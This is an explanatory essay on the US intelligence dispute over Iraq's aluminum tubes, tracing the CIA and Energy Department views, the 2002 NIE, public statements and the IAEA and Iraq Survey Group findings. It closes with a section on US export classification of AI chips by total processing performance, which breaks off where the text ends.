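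There were reasons to think the disguise was less likely than that. Iraq had declared the rocket and its tubes in 1996, so it had not invented them in response to the seizure or to American newspapers. It could have hidden a centrifuge program behind a real rocket program, but the rocket story would have fooled few of the people Iraq needed to fool. Suppliers and customs officers could not knowingly let Iraq have rocket parts either, which is why the agents talked about cars. Ja'far Diya Ja'far, who had led Iraq's enrichment work before 1991, later told US interviewers that rockets would not have been a very useful cover because Iraq had difficulty importing anything. The story might have worked on inspectors, but none were in Iraq when it ordered the tubes.

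To test whether the rocket explanation was a cover story, the agencies needed evidence that would be hard to fake. Matching the tubes to the Medusa's specifications would have helped little, because a careful deceiver would have ordered tubes that fitted the rocket. Records of how many tubes Iraq had already made into rockets, and how fast it was using up the rest, would have been more useful, since a dwindling stock would explain a large new order. So would dated engineering papers explaining each change in the specification, especially any written before the tubes became controversial. Drawings of an 81 mm rotor, equipment for thinning the tube walls to 1 mm, or a large order for matching end caps would have been very hard to explain if the tubes were meant for rockets.

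Knowing which factory was expecting the tubes would also have helped. According to an Australian television report cited by Albright, when American and Jordanian officials arrived to seize the container in 2001, they saw two or so Iraqis who appeared to be waiting for it to clear customs. The men made quick calls on their mobile phones, and the CIA officers told them to leave.

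## How the US agencies reached a majority view

The CIA and the Energy Department took opposite sides on the tubes within a day of each other in April 2001, and neither had changed its position when the NIE came out eighteen months later. For most of that time they wrote separate papers, often for different readers, and hardly had to answer each other. They first had to agree on a joint text about the tubes in September 2002, at an all-day meeting that also covered Iraq's chemical weapons, biological weapons and missiles.

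### Papers that the other side did not see

On 10 April 2001 the CIA told senior officials in a short brief that the tubes "have little use other than for a uranium enrichment program". The brief did not explain this claim, which came largely from one centrifuge analyst at WINPAC, the agency's center for weapons and arms control. The CIA later told the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence that it had first reported on the tubes in the President's Daily Brief, the classified summary the president receives each day. The committee never saw that item, because the White House refused its request for the daily briefs.

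The Energy Department replied on 11 April with a more detailed paper, which gave its reasons for thinking conventional weapons more likely.

Between July 2001 and July 2002 the CIA issued at least nine more assessments that discussed the tubes. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, none added to the arguments the agency had made on 2 July 2001. Most went only to senior policymakers, and analysts at other agencies could not read them. The CIA explained that it had written them for the president, in answer to particular questions, or on very narrow subjects.

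Those are ordinary reasons for limiting a paper's circulation, but the Energy Department's specialists could not correct papers they never received. An official who read the same claim ten times in a year might well have thought the evidence was growing. The CIA did not publish a detailed explanation of its view until 1 August 2002, and it was one page long. The Energy Department had published its eight-page analysis almost a year earlier.

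The Defense Intelligence Agency did know about the dispute. In August 2001 its analysts wrote an internal paper that described both positions and called the CIA's presentation "very compelling". They also copied the CIA's mistaken figure for the wall thickness of Zippe's rotor, so the agency's support for the CIA was partly based on the CIA's own work.

### A second opinion in one day

In September 2002 the CIA was preparing a longer paper, *Iraq's Hunt for Aluminum Tubes*, and asked outside contractors for their opinion. It gave them intelligence reports and analysis on 16 September, and they delivered their findings the next day. They agreed with the CIA about both centrifuges and rockets.

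On rockets, the contractors had NGIC's analysis, but they did not ask to speak to NGIC or the Energy Department. "This was internal to the agency," one of them told the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence. Another had once received a tutorial on 81 mm rockets from an Energy Department analyst, but it had meant little to him because he had not yet heard of the controversy. A day might have been long enough for the contractors to check a stress calculation, but not to learn what rockets Iraq made unless someone told them. The committee called the exercise "collective rationalization". It also found that nobody had used the agencies' established methods for challenging assumptions, such as assigning a team to argue the opposite case.

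As director of central intelligence, George Tenet ran the CIA and also led the intelligence agencies as a group. He testified that he did not know about the debate until mid-September 2002, when it was about seventeen months old. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence concluded that until then he could have given the president only the CIA's view. This is hard to reconcile with the WMD Commission's finding that the CIA did mention the disagreement when it told senior policymakers what it thought the tubes were for. Perhaps the CIA included the caveat but it made little impression.

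### Nineteen days

Democratic senators on the intelligence committee started asking for a National Intelligence Estimate (NIE) on 9 September 2002, because Congress was about to debate a war without one. Tenet had ordered it by the morning of the 12th. The National Intelligence Council, the office that produces these estimates, sent out a draft on the 23rd, met with the agencies' analysts on the 25th and circulated a revision on the 26th. The agency heads approved the NIE on 1 October, and it went to print that day.

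The council's officers said they would ideally have about three months for an NIE. Their guidelines allowed a "fast track" of two to three weeks, so the schedule was unusual but within the rules. To meet it, the officers built the draft from existing papers and took the majority's text on the tubes from *Iraq's Hunt for Aluminum Tubes*. This gave the CIA an advantage because its argument was already the main text before the meeting began, and anyone who disagreed had to get it changed or write a dissent.

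The council also skipped its usual review by a panel of outside experts. Its vice chairman told the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence that such a panel would only have been an "amen chorus", because "there was nobody out there with different views". This was wrong about the tubes, though it may have been nearly true of Iraq's weapons in general. Houston Wood and the IAEA's specialists had already concluded that the tubes were unlikely to be for centrifuges.

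### Counting the agencies

The table shows where the main agencies stood after the meeting of 25 September.

| Agency | Likely use of the tubes | Had Iraq restarted its nuclear program? | Main field |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIA | Centrifuges | Yes | General intelligence, with a centrifuge specialist |
| Defense Intelligence Agency | Centrifuges | Yes | Foreign armed forces and their weapons |
| National Security Agency | Centrifuges | Yes | Intercepted communications |
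| National Imagery and Mapping Agency | Centrifuges | Yes | Satellite images |
| Energy Department | Rockets | Yes | Nuclear technology, including centrifuges |
| INR | Rockets | Not shown | Analysis for diplomats |

The National Ground Intelligence Center sent nobody to the meeting on the National Intelligence Estimate, where the Defense Intelligence Agency represented it. The estimate cited the center's opinion on rockets, but its analysts were absent, so nobody at the meeting could ask them which rockets they had looked at.

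The formal rule was that an NIE belonged to the director, according to Sherman Kent, who ran the board responsible for these estimates from 1952 to 1967. The agency chiefs could try to persuade the director or record a dissent in a footnote, but "they could not outvote him". In 2002 the director also ran the CIA, one of the two main parties to the dispute. Albright, however, describes the process as a vote in which roughly ten agencies had one vote each and the two sides competed for a majority. The key judgment on the tubes opened with the words "Most agencies believe", so readers learned that there was a majority before they reached the arguments.

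Outside experts complained to Albright that agencies with no technical knowledge of centrifuges far outnumbered those that had it. Peter Zimmerman, a scientist then on the staff of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, later said that majority votes make poor science. A count can still be informative if the people being counted have each worked out the answer for themselves. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of the six agencies in the table is right 70% of the time, that they work independently, and that the two uses start out equally likely. Four agencies against two then gives these odds in favor of centrifuges:

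(0.7 ÷ 0.3)⁴ × (0.3 ÷ 0.7)² ≈ 5.4 to 1

Now suppose that three of the four are repeating the CIA's judgment, and that INR is repeating the Energy Department's. Only two judgments are left, and they cancel out, so the odds fall to 1 to 1. If the Energy Department is right 85% of the time on centrifuges because it employs the specialists, the odds become:

(0.7 ÷ 0.3) × (0.15 ÷ 0.85) ≈ 0.41 to 1

The same count of four to two then gives about a 29% chance that the tubes were for centrifuges. The real agencies did not simply copy one another, but INR openly relied on the Energy Department's experts, and the Defense Intelligence Agency had relied on the CIA.

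### How the dissents appeared in print

The NIE disclosed the disagreement. The key judgments, the summary at the front, included a one-sentence dissent in parentheses saying that the Energy Department agreed Iraq was restarting its program but thought the tubes were probably not part of it. INR wrote in a separate box there that Iraq's activities did not "add up to a compelling case" for a comprehensive effort to get nuclear weapons. Both explained their views on the tubes at length in text boxes further back.

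The rush caused a layout error too. INR also doubted the reports that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa, and the drafters accidentally printed that dissent in the section on the tubes.

### The Energy Department's split position

The department's analysts could logically reject the tubes as evidence and still believe that Iraq had restarted its program, but the quality of the remaining evidence was a problem. In August 2001 they wrote that they could not tell whether Iraq had begun to restart the program. By July 2002 they thought it was trying to, citing its efforts to buy magnets, Saddam Hussein's meetings with nuclear scientists and the possible attempt to buy uranium from Niger.

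The WMD Commission found this case very weak. The department conceded that there was no evidence that the magnets were for a nuclear program, and no other agency put much weight on the uranium reports, which turned out to be based on forged documents. The officer in charge of the NIE's nuclear section had questioned the department about its reasoning at the September meeting but still did not fully understand it. Another former senior intelligence official said the position had "made sense politically but not substantively".

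The department's own analyst at the meeting denied that anyone had applied political pressure. But he also told the commission that the department "didn't want to come out before the war" and say that Iraq was not rebuilding its program. The Arms Control Association's *Commission Slams WMD Intelligence* cites this remark as a possible illustration of the climate in which analysts worked. Levi calls the department "the only consistent bright spot" in the affair. That is fair to its work on the tubes. But the department also agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its program, which left INR as the only agency to dissent and allowed the majority to say that even the leading skeptics about the tubes believed in the program.

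### The committee nobody asked

The government already had a body for technical questions of this kind, the Joint Atomic Energy Intelligence Committee. It had advised directors of central intelligence for decades and had reported on Iraq's nuclear program in 1997 and 1999. A knowledgeable US official told Albright that the committee never evaluated the tubes. Albright thinks Tenet could have asked for its judgment instead of leaving the matter to the NIE. He also complained to the Union of Concerned Scientists, for *Evidence on Iraq's Aluminum Tubes Misrepresented*, that "a proper technical adjudication" had never taken place although there was plenty of time for one.

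The committee might have split along the same lines, since it too had to draw on the agencies' experts. But specialists writing a joint technical report would have found it harder to avoid the question of how thick Zippe's rotor walls were.

In late September 2002, Zimmerman helped arrange two classified briefings for the Senate Foreign Relations Committee and its staff, at which both sides presented their findings. According to Albright, many on the committee came away thinking the tubes were more likely meant for rockets. Most other members of Congress heard little of the debate before they voted on the war.

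### The claim in public

By then the administration had been using the tubes publicly as evidence against Iraq for weeks. On 8 September 2002 the *New York Times* reported, citing unnamed officials, that Iraq was seeking the tubes for centrifuges and that no other explanation was likely. On television that day, Condoleezza Rice said the tubes were suited only to nuclear programs and warned against waiting for a smoking gun that might be "a mushroom cloud". Vice President Dick Cheney, also on television, named the tubes as equipment that Saddam Hussein needed to enrich uranium.

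Neither mentioned rockets or the disagreement among the agencies, and Rice claimed more than even the CIA did. The timing also casts doubt on the idea that officials were passing on the agencies' considered view. The first request from a senator for an NIE came a day later, and Tenet, by his own account, did not yet know about the dispute.

On 13 September the *New York Times* reported the dissent in the same article as the official's assurance about the experts at Oak Ridge. The agency's contractors did not see the intelligence until three days later. Albright, who had told one of the reporters about the critics, thought the article trivialized them and began publishing rebuttals. He was a participant in the argument as well as its historian, which may have affected his account of people's motives.

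The dissents were left out again after the NIE. In December 2002 Iraq gave the UN a long declaration about its weapons programs. The CIA reviewed it in a paper titled "U.S. Analysis", which faulted Iraq for failing to explain the tubes and the uranium from Niger. The paper went to the president without mentioning the contrary views of INR and the Energy Department. When an INR analyst complained, a CIA analyst replied that every agency had been invited to take part. The INR analyst answered that he and his Energy Department colleagues had read the declaration at the CIA, but had left before the talking points were written and had not known there would be any. The CIA issued more talking points on 30 December, again without the dissents. An Energy Department analyst predicted in an e-mail that the administration would "ultimately look foolish" over "the tubes and Niger".

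### Powell's speech

Colin Powell was more careful than Rice and Cheney had been. He told the Security Council on 5 February 2003 that there was disagreement about the tubes. But he said that "most US experts" thought they were for centrifuges, and attributed the rocket explanation to "other experts, and the Iraqis themselves".

The NIE had said "most agencies". Powell changed "agencies" to "experts", which turned a count of organizations into a claim about specialists, and most centrifuge specialists held the opposite view. He did not tell the Council that the department responsible for American centrifuge development was among the doubters. Wood told an Australian television program that Powell's remark was "like a slap in the face" to his friends in the department, because it grouped them with the Iraqis.

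Powell also told the Council that the tubes' tolerances far exceeded "US requirements for comparable rockets". He did not say that the Pentagon's rocket engineers, who agreed that the tubes were more precise than American ones, thought them perfectly usable in rockets. He also did not mention the Nasser 81 or the reasons IAEA inspectors had found for the tighter tolerances.

IAEA officials had described their doubts to Powell in Washington in December, and he had replied that the tubes were giving him a headache. The Energy Department and INR both sent comments on drafts of his speech, which Albright says were ignored. Greg Thielmann, a former senior INR official, said the reason was that Powell served the president, who had made clear what he wanted to convince the world of.

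### Bad analysis or political pressure

The two main official inquiries agreed that the agencies could have reached the right answer with the information they had. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence concluded that the available intelligence indicated the tubes were for rockets, and that the NIE was wrong to say that their material and dimensions exceeded what rockets needed. It also agreed with INR that the intelligence did not support the judgment that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program.

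Both inquiries attributed this to poor analysis. In its letter to the president, the WMD Commission called the agencies "dead wrong" on almost everything about Iraq's weapons, but found no sign that they had distorted the evidence and said they had told him what they believed. The Senate committee blamed "group think", meaning that analysts assumed that Iraq had weapons programs, read ambiguous evidence as support for that and did not test the assumption. The committee found no evidence that political pressure had caused the exaggerations.

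Albright gives more weight to fear. Government experts were nervous about discussing the tubes with him after the president and his advisers had spoken. One said the president had spoken and that was the end of the story. Another telephoned anonymously to encourage him, and complained that people in the administration could release whatever they liked and "expect us to be silent". In a supplement to the 2004 Senate report, three Democratic senators claimed that officials had repeatedly given analysts the same task to press them to revise their judgments.

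The timing suggests that politics did not cause the original error. The CIA took its position in April 2001, well before the administration began its public case for war, and had its own reasons to keep that position. Its officers had taken part in an international operation to seize the tubes, and would have looked foolish if the tubes turned out to be parts for short-range rockets. The agency also believed that the Energy Department had underestimated Iraq before 1991 and was doing so again. One of the Pentagon's rocket engineers thought that the CIA analyst who consulted him "had an agenda" and wanted a particular answer, but he did not connect the analyst's pressure with the White House.

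Politics explains the later stages better. It can account for experts' reluctance to contradict the president in public, and it probably affected the Energy Department's split position, even though the department's analyst said nobody had pressured him. Asking analysts whether anyone pressured them will miss this kind of influence, because nobody has to give an order. The WMD Commission acknowledged that analysts worked in an environment that did not encourage skepticism.

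The commission also had no authority to investigate how policymakers used the intelligence they received, so its finding about pressure did not show that the speeches had used the intelligence fairly. The Senate committee postponed that subject in 2004 and examined it in a second phase. When the last report from that phase came out, Senator Jay Rockefeller said that the administration had "repeatedly presented intelligence as fact" when it was unsubstantiated, contradicted or nonexistent, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Senate Committee Issues Reports on Pre-War Iraq Intel*.

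## How the IAEA investigated, and what was found after the war

The IAEA faced the same question as the US agencies, and for more than a year it could not inspect Iraqi factories either, but it had its inspectors' records from the 1990s. When inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002, they knew from those records what to look for. By March 2003 they could explain the tubes' tight tolerances, which had been the best remaining argument that the tubes were not for rockets.

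### Two briefings in Vienna

The IAEA team responsible for Iraq learned of the tube order early in the summer of 2001. According to Albright, its members quickly recognized the dimensions, which matched those of the rocket tubes Iraq had declared in 1996. The team had files on Iraq's purchases of those tubes going back to the late 1980s. The files also showed that the stock had shrunk to about 50,000 tubes by 1998, as Iraq made rockets and some of the tubes spoiled. The new order was therefore most likely for making more of the same rockets. At this stage the inspectors argued only that the tubes might not be exclusively for centrifuges.

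The CIA's centrifuge analyst presented his case to the IAEA's specialists in Vienna in July 2001 but failed to persuade them. One official told Albright that the analyst did not know about Iraq's earlier orders for such tubes or about the rockets. The analyst also did not mention tolerances, which became central to the CIA's case a year later. Two senior IAEA officials said they had since learned that he reported back that the IAEA supported him. Their account is secondhand, and they disagreed with him.

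He returned on 22 January 2003, eight weeks after inspectors had gone back into Iraq. He reportedly told the IAEA's experts that they were making a serious mistake and that the rocket story was a transparent Iraqi lie. He called the tubes "overspecified" and the alloy "excessively strong". He was more cautious in his slides, which described the tubes as unsuited to rockets and much more likely to be for centrifuges, but did not rule rockets out. Other agencies normally review any briefing for a UN body, but he used none of the corrections the Energy Department had sent him.

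### Inspections from November 2002

Inspections resumed on 27 November 2002, under a Security Council resolution that gave inspectors wider powers. The IAEA's *Fifteenth Consolidated Report of the Director General* records 237 inspections at about 148 locations by 17 March 2003, most of them unannounced. The inspections covered every route to a bomb, but the main concern about centrifuges was the tubes.

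The inspectors visited the factories that made the 81 mm rocket and confirmed that they were producing it. They asked Iraq for the sample tubes that prospective suppliers had sent. A separate team of technical experts, customs investigators and computer forensic specialists visited trading companies and the purchasing departments of state factories. The team copied about 4,000 pages and 100 gigabytes of data, including tenders, offers, contracts and letters. A search of Al Najah's office turned up its correspondence about the tubes.

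Interviews were harder to arrange. Iraqi scientists at first refused to speak without an official observer, then agreed to do so only if they could tape the conversation. The inspectors interviewed 17 people at places the IAEA had chosen, but only two spoke alone and untaped. Anyone who knew of a secret program had strong reasons to keep quiet under these conditions, so the interviews were more useful for explaining documents than for ruling out such a program.

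The IAEA also brought in centrifuge manufacturing specialists from the United States, Germany, the Netherlands and Britain to judge whether Iraq could have turned the tubes into working centrifuges. That depended on Iraq's people and tools as well as on the tubes. The inspectors found that fewer than a third of the staff of Iraq's old centrifuge group still worked at its successor company.

While investigating the tubes, inspectors found papers that at first seemed to be evidence against Iraq. The papers concerned purchases of carbon fiber, the material of Iraq's best rotors before 1991. Inspectors found that the fiber's specifications did not appear to match those needed for rotors, then watched Iraqi workers use it for something else and took samples. Mohamed ElBaradei reported this to the Security Council on 14 February, in a statement published as *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in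 Iraq* (2003), and said the agency would keep investigating.

### The paper trail behind the tolerances

The inspectors still had to explain why Iraq wanted the same tubes made so much more precisely than before. Iraq gave them design documents, purchase records and minutes of committee meetings, and they found other papers on unannounced visits. With these records, they could check whether each change in the specification came from an engineering decision.

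Before 1987, Iraq bought more than 100,000 Medusa rockets from Italy. It had no drawings of them, so its engineers measured a small number of rockets and used those measurements to set the dimensions and tolerances of their copies. This was a poor way to set tolerances, because a few samples show a part's size but not how much it can vary before the rocket fails. The first copies worked badly, and the project made little progress for long periods. ElBaradei told the Council on 7 March, in an update also titled *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*, that several committees had reviewed the project and that each had changed the specifications and tolerances.

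The most important committee met in 2000. The Iraq Survey Group later learned that Huwaysh, head of the Military Industrialization Commission, had set it up to improve the rocket's accuracy. Its 17 members included the rocket's lead designer, and its chairman ran the Rashid State Company, which helped make the rocket. The committee finished in September, about six months before US agencies heard of the tubes. It concluded that the rockets varied too much in range and accuracy, and decided to make them more uniform in weight. The lead designer said the committee allowed the mass of the rocket body to vary by only 30 grams, and that this limit determined the new diameters.

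The table shows what each specification permitted, using figures that the Iraq Survey Group took from Iraqi drawings and other documents.

| Specification | Outside diameter | Inside diameter | Mass of finished tube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Italian rocket | 81.0 to 81.4 mm | 74.4 to 74.9 mm | – |
| Iraqi drawing, 1993 | 80.8 to 81.2 mm | 74.1 to 74.5 mm | 1,820 g ± 100 g |
| Iraqi drawing, 1997 | 80.8 to 81.2 mm | 74.1 to 74.5 mm | 1,820 g ± 150 g |
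| After the committee of 2000 | 80.9 to 81.0 mm | 74.4 to 74.5 mm | 1,828 g ± 30 g |
| Tubes made in Iraq, 2003 | 80.9 to 81.2 mm | 74.4 to 74.6 mm | – |

A short calculation supports the designer's account. The finished tube is 868 mm long, and the alloy weighs about 2.81 grams per cubic centimeter. Ignoring the threads, taking 0.1 mm off the outside diameter removes about 31 grams, and adding 0.1 mm to the inside diameter removes about 28.5 grams:

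31 g + 28.5 g ≈ 60 g, or 30 g either side of the midpoint

The range of diameters the committee allowed therefore produces almost exactly the variation in mass it had set as a limit. For the older drawings, the same calculation gives about 119 grams either way, which lies between the two limits written on them. The match does not prove whether the committee chose the diameters or the mass limit first. But rockets fly more alike when their mass is uniform, whereas a centrifuge builder who planned to machine away most of each tube would have had no reason to control its original weight so closely.

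Albright reports that the inspectors found five versions of the same purchase request in Baghdad. The first, from the trader Ahmed al-Barak, was typed, with handwritten notes. It set tighter tolerances on outside diameter and wall thickness than the order from the 1980s, and added one for roundness. Later versions, sent through the Dubai company TT S.A., added a requirement for straightness. But the later versions also allowed twice as much variation in wall thickness as Barak's, although Powell had told the Council that successive batches showed "a progression to higher and higher levels of specification".

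The inspectors also found and interviewed the man who had set the tolerances. He said that a rocket had stuck in its launch tube and blown up during a test, and that he wanted to prevent this and make the rocket more accurate. He was not responsible for the overall cost. His account at least partly answered the CIA's question of why anyone would make a rocket motor needlessly expensive.

TT S.A. also made the odd request that suppliers ship the tubes upright. The inspectors suspected that this was to keep rainwater from collecting in them, as it had in older tubes stored on their sides. The request could also suggest a worry about bending, but Iraq was evidently not very worried about that, because it packed its finished rockets horizontally, supported at only two narrow points.

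Stock records showed that Iraq placed the order when it did because it expected to run short of usable tubes. An Iraqi company had worked out how to save the less corroded tubes from the 1980s by machining and anodizing them and rejecting any with white pits. It wrote unclassified reports on this work, unlike the engineers in Iraq's old centrifuge program. Iraq saved fewer than 20,000 of the original 160,000 tubes. By the end of 2002 it had made about 13,000 of them into rockets and had about 7,000 good tubes left, enough for roughly eight months at the usual rate of production. Iraq had foreseen the shortage in 2000, when it decided to buy 60,000 more.

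This evidence would have been much harder to fake than a match with the rocket's dimensions. Iraq would have had to invent years of committee decisions and make them agree with files in several offices and with the rockets and scrapped tubes that inspectors could see. The IAEA found the Iraqi explanation coherent and consistent.

### From "consistent with" to "not likely"

ElBaradei's public statements became firmer as this evidence came in. On 27 January 2003 he said only that the tubes appeared "consistent with" rockets, which left open the possibility that they were meant for something else.

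On 14 February 2003, IAEA Director General Mohamed ElBaradei said the agency had verified that Iraq was making rockets that used such tubes. But his inspectors were still exploring whether the tubes were meant for centrifuges instead, and had asked Iraq to explain the tight tolerances. This caution was reasonable because, although the rocket factory showed that Iraq had a use for the tubes, Iraq could have wanted some of them for another purpose.

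On 7 March ElBaradei reported that extensive fieldwork and study of documents had uncovered no evidence that Iraq intended to use the tubes for anything except rockets. He said the IAEA team had concluded that Iraq's efforts to import the tubes were "not likely to have been related to the manufacture of centrifuges", and that it was "highly unlikely" that Iraq could have managed the redesign needed to use them that way. The second conclusion was about what Iraq could do, so it did not depend on whether Iraqi officials had been honest about their plans.

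He told the Council, however, that the IAEA would continue to investigate the tubes, and the agency repeated this in its April report. His inspectors had not finished their work, but they had so far found no sign of a revived nuclear program anywhere in Iraq.

### The American response

Powell replied at the same meeting that the material properties and tolerances Iraq required were "more exact, by a factor of 50 percent or more," than was usual for rocket motor casings, according to Albright. A single figure for two different properties is hard to check. It may have come partly from the difference in strength between 7075 aluminum and the cheaper alloy that the CIA had expected. Powell was also comparing Iraq's request with ordinary practice. The IAEA had just explained why Iraq had departed from that practice, and to rebut the explanation Powell would have had to show what was wrong with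 it.

The CIA had been rejecting the inspectors' findings since December. In a September 2006 report, the Senate Intelligence Committee describes a series of CIA papers that did so while giving few details of the findings. In early January the agency told its readers that inspectors found Iraq's "cover story" plausible but difficult to verify. In one version of a 10 January paper, the CIA used a checklist of eight categories and rated the tubes suitable for centrifuges in all eight but for rockets in only two. After the 7 March statement, the CIA wrote that ElBaradei's language was "largely dismissive of what we assess to be indicators of a weapons program".

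The CIA pointed out in some of its papers that the IAEA lacked information that US agencies had. This could have been a good reason to discount the IAEA's findings, but the United States could also have shared more. A government may have to withhold a report to protect its source, though it cannot then expect the report to persuade inspectors. ElBaradei repeatedly asked governments for leads that his inspectors could follow up. The inspectors received more information toward the end, but the IAEA described it as limited in nature and extent.

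### What the Iraq Survey Group found

After the invasion, investigators could read captured documents and question Iraqis who no longer had to fear Saddam Hussein. The Iraq Survey Group also had no obvious reason to favor the IAEA's conclusion. David Kay, who presented its interim findings in October 2003, was an adviser to the director of central intelligence. In September 2002 he had told the BBC that the tubes meant Iraq was "going for a large scale program".

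In September 2004 the Iraq Survey Group concluded that Iraq's interest in the tubes was "best explained by its efforts to produce 81-mm rockets". It found no program to design a centrifuge with an 81 mm aluminum rotor. It interviewed Mahdi Obeidi, the former head of the centrifuge program, as well as the manager who had overseen rotor production and several officials from the rocket project. None of them admitted to any use for the tubes other than rockets.

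Denials are weak evidence on their own, since people hiding a program would also deny it. Obeidi's denial counted for more because he volunteered to Albright that he had hidden about 200 centrifuge drawings, 180 reports and half a dozen components from inspectors since 1991, and he handed them over to the US government. His technical argument also made sense. He told the Iraq Survey Group that Iraq had needed two and a half years to understand a working foreign design, and that he would have hesitated "a million times" before changing its size.

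The group also found that Iraq already had 500 tons of solid 7075 aluminum bars, 120 mm in diameter, and thought Iraq could have made wider tubes from them if it had wanted to revive its centrifuge program. The IAEA had judged it highly unlikely, however, that Iraq's machines and workers could shape aluminum consistently to centrifuge tolerances. Still, Iraq did not need to import tubes in the exact size of a rocket to get strong aluminum for a centrifuge program.

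### The facts that fitted poorly

Some details of the rocket explanation were inconsistent. The chairman of the 2000 committee said that one of its aims was to return the rocket to its Italian design. But that design allowed the outside diameter to vary by 0.4 mm and the inside diameter by 0.5 mm, while the committee allowed only 0.1 mm for each. He also blamed the rocket's scatter mainly on the nozzle and on misaligned parts, whereas other officials blamed differences in mass.

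The Iraqis also gave the IAEA some false information. In a letter dated 6 March 2003, the day before ElBaradei's report, Iraqi officials claimed that rockets made from the old tubes already met the stricter specifications of 2000. A captured quality-control document on the German tubes from the 1980s gives looser figures. The false claim did not help the rocket explanation, because the committee's decision is easier to understand if the old tubes were less uniform. It does show that the inspectors were right to seek evidence beyond Iraq's own statements.

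Iraq began trying to make its own tubes in mid-2002, after failing to get them abroad. Its extrusion press was too weak for the alloy, but a factory made about 50 tubes a day by flow forming, in which rollers stretch thick metal into a longer, thinner tube. These tubes were less precise than the ones Iraq wanted to import, and were allowed to be nearly 1 mm wider near the ends. Workers stacked them or put them in ordinary wooden boxes, ignoring the packing rules for imported tubes. The lead production engineer told Huwaysh that the Iraqi-made tubes would not affect the rocket's performance. They did well in flight tests at the end of 2002, and the army approved the looser design in January 2003.

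Around the same time, that engineer gave Awad Amora, a company based in Syria, the old, strict specification for imported tubes. If the rocket did not need such precise tubes, Iraq had no good engineering reason to keep asking for them.

The Iraq Survey Group explained this mainly by how the Military Industrialization Commission worked. Huwaysh wanted quick results and insisted on approving any change to the design, and his staff feared his anger if a modified rocket failed. The committee of 2000 had tightened some specifications without detailed analysis because its members thought this would help. Some of them reportedly wanted to look effective, or to gain time to fix problems in the factories. If the production engineer accepted a large shipment that later failed inspection, he might have to repay its cost and go to prison until he did. He therefore asked suppliers to limit variation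 in wall thickness to half of what he believed the rocket could tolerate.

Making tubes in Iraq was also slow and expensive, so imports remained attractive. The army approved the looser design only as the Syrian deal was getting under way, probably too late for new drawings to reach a foreign supplier.

Investigators found no centrifuge design, no people working on one, and no use for precision that machining would remove. Iraq would have needed all three if it used the rough local tubes for rockets and wanted the precise foreign ones for centrifuges, although this would explain why it had two standards. The difference in standards is good evidence that Iraq did not need such precise tubes for its rockets, but much weaker evidence that it wanted them for something else, because frightened officials often ask for more than they need.

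The WMD Commission accepted the Iraq Survey Group's findings in 2005 and called the tubes "a precise fit" for Iraq's rockets. The CIA had been slower to change its mind. In 2003 it sent the analyst who had first argued that the tubes were for centrifuges to question Obeidi, who came away convinced that the analyst still believed it. By January 2006 the agency had reconsidered its view of the whole nuclear program. In a retrospective paper quoted by the Senate Intelligence Committee, it wrote that Saddam had probably kept some intention of getting nuclear weapons, but that there were credible claims that he had stopped pursuing them. It also now thought that his prewar encouragement of nuclear scientists was related to air defense. The committee's account of these postwar findings relies on the Iraq Survey Group for the tubes, and quotes no separate CIA judgment on them.

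### What made the difference

In 2001, before they could enter Iraq, the inspectors had leaned toward the view that the tubes were for rockets, as had the Energy Department. Access helped most in explaining why engineers had tightened the tolerances, which analysts outside Iraq could only guess. The inspectors could now read the minutes, count the remaining tubes and question the man who wrote the specification. Former centrifuge builders helped them assess the centrifuge use, while the rocket's engineers and experts from the UN commission that handled Iraq's missiles helped them assess the rocket use.

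This method is hard to repeat elsewhere. Iraq let the inspectors in while the United States was threatening to invade, and ElBaradei acknowledged that Iraq's better cooperation in the final weeks possibly resulted from growing international pressure. Few governments would open their purchasing offices and weapons factories to settle a dispute about one item. A company or government under less pressure might hand over only the papers that helped its case.

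The IAEA's correct conclusion about the tubes did not change American policy, and the administration did not withdraw its claim about them. Settling the question would not have resolved the whole case for war, which also rested on claims about chemical and biological weapons. The IAEA withdrew its staff from Iraq on 17 March 2003 because of the coming attack, and the invasion began three days later. The agency estimated that, with continued Iraqi cooperation, it could have given the Security Council credible assurance within two to three months that Iraq had not revived its nuclear program.

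## Classifying AI chips by measured performance

The IAEA could tell from the tubes' alloy and diameter that they were on a control list, but it needed Iraqi files and interviews to learn what they were for. US export rules apply a similar first test to AI chips. The main list entry, 3A090, classifies chips largely by how much arithmetic they can do per second, regardless of who is buying them. It is the most developed entry of its kind, and the Commerce Department has revised it several times since 2022.

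A chip's top speed is harder to check than a tube's diameter because it depends on the clock rate and on which circuits the maker has left switched on. Officials applying 3A090 therefore usually start from the maker's figures.

### Total processing performance

AI models run mostly on one simple step, in which a chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. Total processing performance (TPP) is based on how many of these steps a chip could do each second at its peak. The formula comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a rule from the Commerce Department office that runs export controls:

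TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-and-add steps per second, in trillions. The formula doubles it because chip makers conventionally count each step as two operations. An exporter can therefore usually take the operations per second from a data sheet and multiply by the bit length of the longer of the two numbers being multiplied. If a chip has several processing units, the exporter adds their scores.

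The bit length is included because chips can do more operations per second on shorter numbers. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, rates its A100 data-center chip at 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and 624 trillion on 8-bit numbers. Both give the same score:

312 × 16 = 4,992 and 624 × 8 = 4,992

The entry's other measure, performance density, is TPP divided by the "applicable die area" in square millimeters. A die is the piece of silicon that carries a chip's circuits. The A100's die measures 826 mm², so its performance density is 4,992 ÷ 826, or about 6.0. Density matters because buyers can often replace one large chip with several small ones. A chip with half the A100's TPP and half its die area would have the same density, and two of them could do about the same work as one A100.

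### The limits since 2022

The first limits came with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), which began to take effect on 7 October 2022. A chip was listed if it scored 4,800 or more on roughly the same measure and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more. The A100 met both criteria. Within weeks Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same TPP of 4,992 but fell outside the entry because its chip-to-chip connection ran at only 400 GB/s.

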